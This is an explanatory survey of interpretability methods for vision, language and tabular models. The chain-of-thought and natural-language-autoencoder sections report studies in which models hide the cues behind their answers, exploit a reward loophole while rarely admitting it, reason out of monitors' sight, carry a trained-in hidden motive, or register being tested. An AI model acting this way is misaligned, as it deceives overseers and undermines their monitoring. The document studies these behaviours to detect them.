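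In image models, context can lead to the wrong name for a unit. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to licence plates but is labelled "car" because cars surround the plates. They avoid this by comparing candidate names with individual patches instead of whole images. They also link units for whole images to units for patches, so that "street" can depend on "crosswalk" and "pedestrian". On a dataset that lists the parts of animals and objects, their links scored 0.89 out of 1 for accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 0.71 for counting which units occurred together. With another SAE design, the difference was smaller, with scores of 0.75 and 0.70.

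In language models, researchers can change a unit's value and observe what the model writes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Sonnet had a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to both text and pictures. When they set the unit's value very high, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. TimeSAE applies the same technique to time series.

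SAE units can also supply the concepts for a bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 name the units of an image classifier's SAE and label about 1,000 images for each, then trained a bottleneck on these labels. The labels for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost roughly $420. The resulting bottleneck classified 72.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with about five concepts accounting for 95% of each decision. The original network classified 76.2% correctly, and the best competing bottleneck they could run on ImageNet 62.2%. When a bottleneck misdiagnosed one skin lesion, it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

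In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) came even closer to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. They used an SAE to find concepts in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 tasks, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's activations. This shows that the bottleneck preserves useful information, but given the results with random words, it doesn't show that the labels are right.

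### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't show how they lead to an answer. Attribution graphs add the connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025, and the company used it to find the two parallel paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It works as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, the layers that process each token separately. The substitute resembles an SAE, but its units predict what those layers output instead of reconstructing their input.
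2. Run the model on one prompt. Fix the attention weights at the values they had in that run, and add error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. Compute how much each active unit contributes directly to each later unit and to the output. With the attention fixed, each contribution is the unit's activation times a weight.
4. Remove the weak connections and name the units that remain.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to units for Texas, and from there to "Austin". This path was only a hypothesis, because the substitute might reach the same answer differently from the original model. The team tested it by suppressing the Texas units in the original model and activating units for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph, because changing the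 intermediate step had the predicted effect on the original model.

The researchers said that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graphs also don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. The method needs no labels, but it does need the model's weights, activations and gradients, as well as a substitute model that takes a lot of compute to train. The open-source library circuit-tracer implements it for several open models.

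### Do the units correspond to anything?

The graphs and many of the bottlenecks rely on units that represent something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this assumption in February 2026, first on artificial data with a known answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in real text. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

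Real models have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that were partly random. One kept the units' directions fixed at random values, another let them move only slightly from a random start, and a third fixed the encoder, which determines when each unit responds. On interpretability, the best of these scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a trained SAE. The table gives the other results for one design on Gemma-2-2B:

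| Measure | Trained SAE | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best unit identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will identify the concept well by chance. Causal editing measures whether changing units can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without also changing its answer for the language people speak in Paris.

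The best baseline on each measure comes close to the trained SAE, but no single baseline does so on both probing and editing. Trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The "near random" directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but they can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction, which is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces that possible similarity to about 0.31, lowered the editing score to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. The extra freedom therefore explains some of the baseline's success, but probably not most of it.

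Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, not SAEs in general. A good interpretability score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a stricter test for vision models. They find the group of units that best matches each concept in human annotations, such as "striped belly", and check whether those units switch on or off correctly between pairs of images edited to differ only in that concept. Of the measures they compared, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. SAEs with more units matched the annotations better but often responded less accurately to the edited images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. Their comparison with untrained SAEs is easier to pass than the one by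 Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs had still learned something.

Another test is to train the SAE again from a different random start and see whether the same units reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the units reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. The stable units mattered much more for reconstructing the activations and predicting the next word. The unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

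Together, the unstable units covered much the same subspace, or set of directions, in every run, so they were not simply noise. But an explanation that depends on one such unit may describe an arbitrary way of dividing up that subspace. The share of unstable units also depends on the design. It was under 1% for the standard SAE with the penalty on active units, though that version explained less of the variance than TopK.

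Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable units disappeared, but the automatic interpretability scores could still be high. Checking whether units recur across runs is therefore useful because it can reveal a problem that those scores miss. But recurrence can't show that an SAE has found every concept, because every run could miss the same rare ones, as most of the designs did on the artificial data.

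## How do you find the words a language model relied on?

You can change text only by whole tokens, and a token's effect depends on the words around it. A model that writes an answer also makes a separate prediction for each token, so there may be hundreds of outputs to explain instead of one.

### One score per word

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it learned in training. The score has a gradient for each of these numbers, even though no word lies halfway between "not" and "very". Integrated Gradients scores every number in the embedding and adds up the results:

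φ(token) = Σ_d (e_d − e′_d) · g_d

Here e is the token's embedding, e′ is the baseline's, and g_d is the average gradient for the embedding's d-th number along the path between them. If an embedding had only two numbers that differed from the baseline's by 0.5 and −0.2, with average gradients of 2 and 3, the token would score (0.5 × 2) + (−0.2 × 3) = 0.4.

Summing the values this way changes the method's results in the sanity check that randomises a network's weights. On images, its heatmaps had still shown the object's outline after randomisation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the test on BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. After they randomised just the last layer, the token scores no longer resembled the original ones. They think this is because embeddings have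 no visible structure like an outline, and because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. Their averages cover only ten examples, but the finding is a good reason not to judge a text method by how it performs on images.

LIME and Shapley-value methods for text usually delete or mask words. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a positive score of 0.8, "bad" 0.1, "not" 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score by 0.4, and adding it after "not" raises the score by 0.4. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, which is 0, while "not" gets 0.3. These values are correct, but a reader could easily conclude that "bad" was irrelevant. Scoring the phrase as a unit avoids this. Partition SHAP, in the shap library, arranges neighbouring tokens in a tree and divides the credit among large branches before smaller ones.

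### The attention debate

Attention weights seemed to offer word scores at no extra cost, since the model computes them anyway. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this idea in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then combine the vectors from all positions:

output = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the vector at position i and aᵢ its attention weight.

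In their first experiment, they compared the weights with gradients and often found only a weak correlation, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recounts. In the second, they searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found some. This can happen because a recurrent network carries information from one position to the next, so two positions can hold nearly the same vector. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce nearly the same output as 0.1 and 0.9.

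Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the second experiment had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so a trained model might never produce the alternatives. They therefore trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They then used the original and alternative weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. The original weights helped this network more, so they did contain information about which words mattered. But on some datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned attention, which leaves little for the weights to explain.

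Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the word with the highest weight influenced the prediction most. A more direct test is to remove words and measure how soon the model changes its decision, as Serrano and Smith did in 2019. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) found that attention combined with its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked more bluntly why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other attribution methods already exist.

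Attention weights can still suggest what to test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses them to find the sentences in a legal case that led a model to predict certain statutes, then removes those sentences and checks whether the predictions change.

### Testing a selection of words

A rationale is a piece of the input that supports the output, such as a few phrases from a film review. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark whose authors include Jain and Wallace, collects texts in which people have marked such passages. Agreement with the marked passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark has two other measures. Suppose a model gives a review a positive score of 0.92:

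| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.92 |
| The review without the chosen words | 0.55 |
| The chosen words alone | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the chosen words, which here is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other words, 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although some later measures reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better.

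Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", either word may be enough for a positive prediction. A rationale with only "superb" would then have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because removing "superb" leaves "brilliant" in the text. Length matters too, because a rationale that includes the whole review has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Both measures also run the model on texts with words removed, which may differ from the texts it was trained on.

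### Which passage did the answer come from?

People often give a language model some documents and ask a question about them. *ContextCite* (2024) treats the whole answer as one output, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. The method resembles LIME:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
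2. Make altered copies of the documents by removing random sentences.
3. For each copy, compute the probability of the original answer, without generating a new one.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

This method requires the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, but no gradients, and the context-cite library implements it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) developed the method and use it to verify statements, remove unhelpful context and detect passages planted to manipulate the model. If no sentence gets a high score, the model may have relied on what it learned in training.

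*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for commercial models that return only text. The method trains a surrogate to recognise which prompts and answers belong together, then uses it to train a second network that selects the prompt sentences that best match a chosen part of the answer. Once trained, the second network needs no further queries to the original model. However, a sentence can match an answer without having influenced it, and the paper describes its attributions as observational, not causal.

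### Influence through earlier sentences

Suppose a prompt reads "Tom has 3 bags of 4 apples. He eats 2. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10." To explain "12 − 2 = 10", a direct method removes parts of the prompt but leaves "3 × 4 = 12" in place. The 12 is still in the model's input, so removing the sentence about the bags may have little effect.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one, including sentences the model wrote itself. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. (Anthropic's attribution graphs connect units inside a model, whereas these connect pieces of text.) The scores for the apple problem might be:

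| Generated sentence | Bags | Eats 2 | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A direct method would give the bags 0.1 and the eating 0.3. CAGE also passes on the 0.6 that came through the first calculation. The bags then get 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and the eating gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. For longer answers, a matrix formula adds up all the routes:

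Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A holds the direct influences and I is the identity matrix. CAGE can use any attribution method that scores one generated token at a time, so the access it needs depends on that method.

Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without CAGE on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. On maths questions with irrelevant sentences added, they measured how many of the relevant sentences got a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved the results in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The largest gains were for methods that replace sentences. For Integrated Gradients, CAGE improved the results on two models and made them slightly worse on the other two. The measure assumes that all relevant sentences should count about equally, but the model may not rely on them equally.

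A second test removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original answer became unlikely. CAGE won all 80 main comparisons, with average gains of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the maths questions. This is better evidence because it depends on the model's behaviour rather than on a person's idea of what is relevant. However, Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite, and CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that made the answer less likely.

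### Keeping the same number of words

Removal tests can favour a method for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Two existing measures, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, treat a token's score as a probability. Soft-NS keeps a token scored 0.8 in 80% of its trials and sets its embedding to zero in the rest. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how much this matters on film reviews:

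| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores beat every established method only because they keep more words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. If π is 0.6, then α is 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

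With this correction, every method beat random scores on average for sufficiency, but none was clearly best. Attention did about as well as the gradient methods. On the film-review dataset, which was plotted in detail, most methods had an advantage only when the test kept more than half of the words. For comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but its lead on one of them was small, at 0.520 compared with 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random scores. Several established methods did worse than random. These results are weak for methods in everyday use, but the test may be partly responsible, because a text with zeroed embeddings is still an unfamiliar input. The Inseq library implements the established methods for models that generate text.

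### Favourite words and positions

Some methods also tend to give higher scores to certain positions or kinds of token. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The models had nothing to learn, so the highest-scoring token should have appeared equally often at every position.

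On a scale where 0 means perfectly even and 1 means completely uneven, the plain gradient scored 0.66 for ModernBERT on the full stops and commas and strongly favoured the first token. LIME scored 0.07. ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and tied on the third, but it had more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that disagreed most with the others also had the strongest position bias. This is a reason to suspect that method's explanations, but they may still be faithful. A network trained on random labels may itself respond to the first token for no good reason, and a faithful explanation would then highlight that token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency could not show whether the explanations were faithful, because both scores were close to zero for every method.

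Kamp and colleagues also tested real text. They combined three sentences that each described a cause and its effect, and used all six possible orders so that each sentence appeared equally often in each position. Both models classified almost every text correctly. The explanations for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, while the bias for ModernBERT varied from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP. These biases were much smaller than when the models had no real pattern to learn.

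### Models trained to be explained

Madsen and colleagues argue that such problems arise because developers train a model to predict and only afterwards ask it to support explanations. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the model's input or internal values. If "not" has a score of 2, removing it should lower the output by about 2.
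- Validity: the model has trained on the kind of change that the test makes.

Their model, Steerling-8B, was trained on masked text, so replacing a word with the mask token meets the second condition. This training doesn't guarantee the first condition, because the model's Integrated Gradients scores can differ from the effect of masking each word. The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern concepts, so they don't show how closely the word scores match the effects of masking.

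The model is on firmer ground with concepts. Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the activations as a sum, so the score of each possible next token is exactly

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

An automated system labelled the roughly 33,000 named concepts in the training texts. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 88% of the size of the contributions to a typical prediction, but this doesn't mean that a person can understand 88% of the prediction, because the figure includes the unnamed concepts. The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its answer, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused the answer.

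To use this method, developers must control the model's training and have labels for more than a trillion tokens, although the concept module adds only about 4% to the model's parameters. Masking can also reduce performance. In the first stage of training, the share of masked words rose towards 80%, and the model lost about a quarter of its peak score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The score rose above that peak after a second stage with more varied masking.

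Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Smaller experiments that added the concept module to otherwise similar models isolate it better, and in these Madsen and colleagues found no sign that the performance loss grows with scale.

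## Can a language model's reasoning be explained in words?

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 to justify a sum it had already finished. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model instead writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the answer can depend on them. Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words.

A justification written after the answer can't have influenced it, so at best it accurately reports how the model reached that answer. Reasoning that the model writes before answering can be part of the computation, although the model may also reach its answer in another way. Researchers can test both using only the model's outputs, provided the vendor shows the reasoning. Describing the model's activations in words requires access to its internals and a lot of training.

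### Planting a cue

The most common test of written reasoning gives the model a reason that the researcher already knows about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor prefers B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested option.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

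Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). On 13 reasoning tasks, the cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

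In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the cues that change their answers. The six kinds of cue included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six set-ups it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

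Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got similar results with three small models, whose reasoning left out the cue in at least 80% of the switched answers. They argue, however, that leaving out the cue may only make the reasoning incomplete. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it didn't mention the cue.

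Both results can be true of the same text. For example, a professor's remark might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and that argument might then lead to the answer. The argument is a real step in the computation, but a reader can't learn from it why the model argued for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the cue:

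1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of switched answers, c is the number that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. If 2 of 10 answers mention it, the result is 0.2 for one attempt and 0.67 for four. With the professor cue, one model came close to 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For cues in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts hardly helped.

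Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as evidence of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. This evidence is weak, because a 13% chance of mentioning the cue in each attempt would produce a score of 0.9 in 16 attempts. The increase also helps users little, because they usually see only one answer.

Written reasoning also becomes less informative when a model can solve a problem without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text.

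### Asking the model for an edit that flips its answer

A model can also explain its answer by editing the input so that the answer would change. This is called a counterfactual self-explanation, and it is easy to check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to decide whether a film review was positive and whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Each model classified a text, made a minimal edit that should reverse the label, and classified the edited text.

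The study measures three things:

- Faithfulness is the share of edits that change the model's own answer.
- Minimality is how close the edited text stays to the original. The main measure is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.
- Human alignment is the share of changes that fall inside passages people had marked as evidence. If three of four changes do, the score is 0.75.

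The table compares the smallest model in each family (1 or 1.5 billion parameters) with the largest (70 or 72 billion), averaged over three ways of prompting:

| Task and family | Faithfulness, smallest | Faithfulness, largest | Human alignment, smallest | Human alignment, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 0.042 | 0.893 | 0.334 | 0.500 |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 0.124 | 0.873 | 0.298 | 0.585 |
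| Does it follow?, Llama | 0.198 | 0.885 | 0.257 | 0.505 |
| Does it follow?, Qwen | 0.514 | 0.936 | 0.341 | 0.498 |

Each doubling of model size raised faithfulness by about 12 percentage points. Size affected minimality much less, so the larger models did not succeed simply by rewriting more of the text.

In one version of the prompt, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only those. This version gave the best human alignment in 15 of 20 settings and the closest edits in 15 of 20. In the full results, it raised faithfulness in 11 of the 20 settings compared with the plain prompt, although Kalyvas and colleagues write that it lowered faithfulness. Faithfulness fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, whose explanations looked better to people but described the model less well.

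A successful flip proves that the edit changes the model's answer, but a capable model could find such an edit without any special knowledge of itself, since it can predict that replacing "dull" with "gripping" makes almost any reader judge a review more positive.

### Training for faithful explanations

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turn the cue test into a reward for reinforcement learning. They insert a word or a hint into a question, record whether the answer changes, and ask the model to explain its new answer. The reward is

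r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to wanting credit, the explanation should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The training data contain equal numbers of both cases, so mentioning every insertion earns only half the reward.

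Before training, the correlation between I and M was near zero. After training, the correlation for inserted words rose to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.536 means that the explanation is right about the insertion 77% of the time. For hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports correlations of 0.664 and 0.607. It reports the same two figures for another training method, which taught models to predict the influence of a hint rather than mention it, so one pair may be a mistake.

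The skill transferred to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on single words reached only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer from words to hints. Cheah and colleagues computed I only once, from the untrained model, so part of the improvement may come from answers shifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of causes. They searched conversations, most of them real, for unexpected answers, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

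Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on planted cues absent from the training data. To see whether this came from self-knowledge, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training apparently taught general facts about a model's behaviour that another model can learn equally well.

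Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger models with details that were stated confidently but often wrong.

### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't depend on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text, z, and tries to rebuild the activation. Training proceeds in three steps:

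1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and writes down what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. Both copies start by learning from these summaries.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers.
3. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is its reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

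This objective doesn't require readable English, but the summaries in step 1 provide a readable style, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from it. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies had apparently not developed a private code.

The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. For three Claude models, this fraction was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

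An NLA needs the model's weights and activations, and enough computing power to train two copies of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code and trained NLAs for several open models.

The team checked some descriptions by intervening in the model. In the middle of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 would end the next line with "rabbit". The team rewrote the text to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Descriptions also helped explain why early versions of the model answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

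Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

The main limitation is that the descriptions contain false statements. For the couplet, the NLA's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims about the input stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and confirming them by other means. But they could check only claims about the input, not claims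 about what the model was doing with it.

Each NLA also reads only one layer. It generates about 500 tokens per activation, so it is too slow to run on every token of a long conversation.

### What does a good reconstruction prove?

An accurate reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information for the reconstructor to find roughly the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the text can do this without describing the activation correctly. Suppose a description reads "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the reconstructor uses only the first half, as it may, the second half could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

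Other work also suggests that a description can help reconstruct an activation without being accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the system could turn activations into text and back, not that the descriptions were good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

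The mouse experiment answers part of this objection, because changing the words changed what the model wrote. But it tested a plan with a visible result, and the objection is harder to answer when the NLA's text suggests that the model has recognised a test. Anthropic reports that such text appeared on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic prompts tended to make it rarer. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

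Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and scored them on several tasks throughout training. Every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a maths problem or when a passage had been written. They suggest that facts that contribute little to reconstruction get crowded out.

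They also rewarded the verbaliser for claims that another model judged to be true. Doing this briefly at the end of training substantially reduced false claims about the text. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which makes them harder to get wrong.

The descriptions can still add information. Qwen3-8B predicted an essay writer's native language more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay itself, under almost every wording of the question. Its activations apparently contained the information, but it did not use it when asked.

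Information about what caused an answer is much rarer. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the other model's behaviour. Neither NLA descriptions nor sparse autoencoders improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. NLAs may do better in audits of specially trained models because a hidden motive shows up as a topic that is absent from the prompt. In the function example, the parameter names were already visible, but only renaming them showed that they had caused the mistake.

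## How are predictions from tables explained?

Predictions from tables are easier to explain than predictions from images or text, because the columns already have names and there are often only a few dozen of them. O'Brien Quinn, Sedky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis* that tables are also the main type of data companies handle. Companies use them, for example, to assess loan applications, detect fraud and price insurance.

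Three properties of tables make predictions harder to explain. Columns often correlate, so several of them can carry the same information. A categorical column such as type of housing has no natural zero or order, and many models split it into several yes-or-no columns whose scores have to be added together to get a score for the original column. Missing values can be informative, since applicants who leave the income field blank may differ from those who fill it in.

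### Models that people can read

With a table, a developer can often choose a model that needs no separate explanation. The standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which adds up one term per column. The total is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether an applicant will default on a loan:

| Part of the sum | Log-odds of default |
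|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 |
| Income | −0.5 |
| Debt | +1.2 |
| Late payments | +0.8 |
| Total | −0.5 |

The risk is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. Without the late-payment term of 0.8, the total would be −1.3 and the risk 21%. For someone whose total would otherwise be −2.0, the same 0.8 raises the risk from 12% to 23%. A term therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on the rest of the total.

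In logistic regression, each extra late payment adds the same amount. An additive model replaces these straight lines with curves:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

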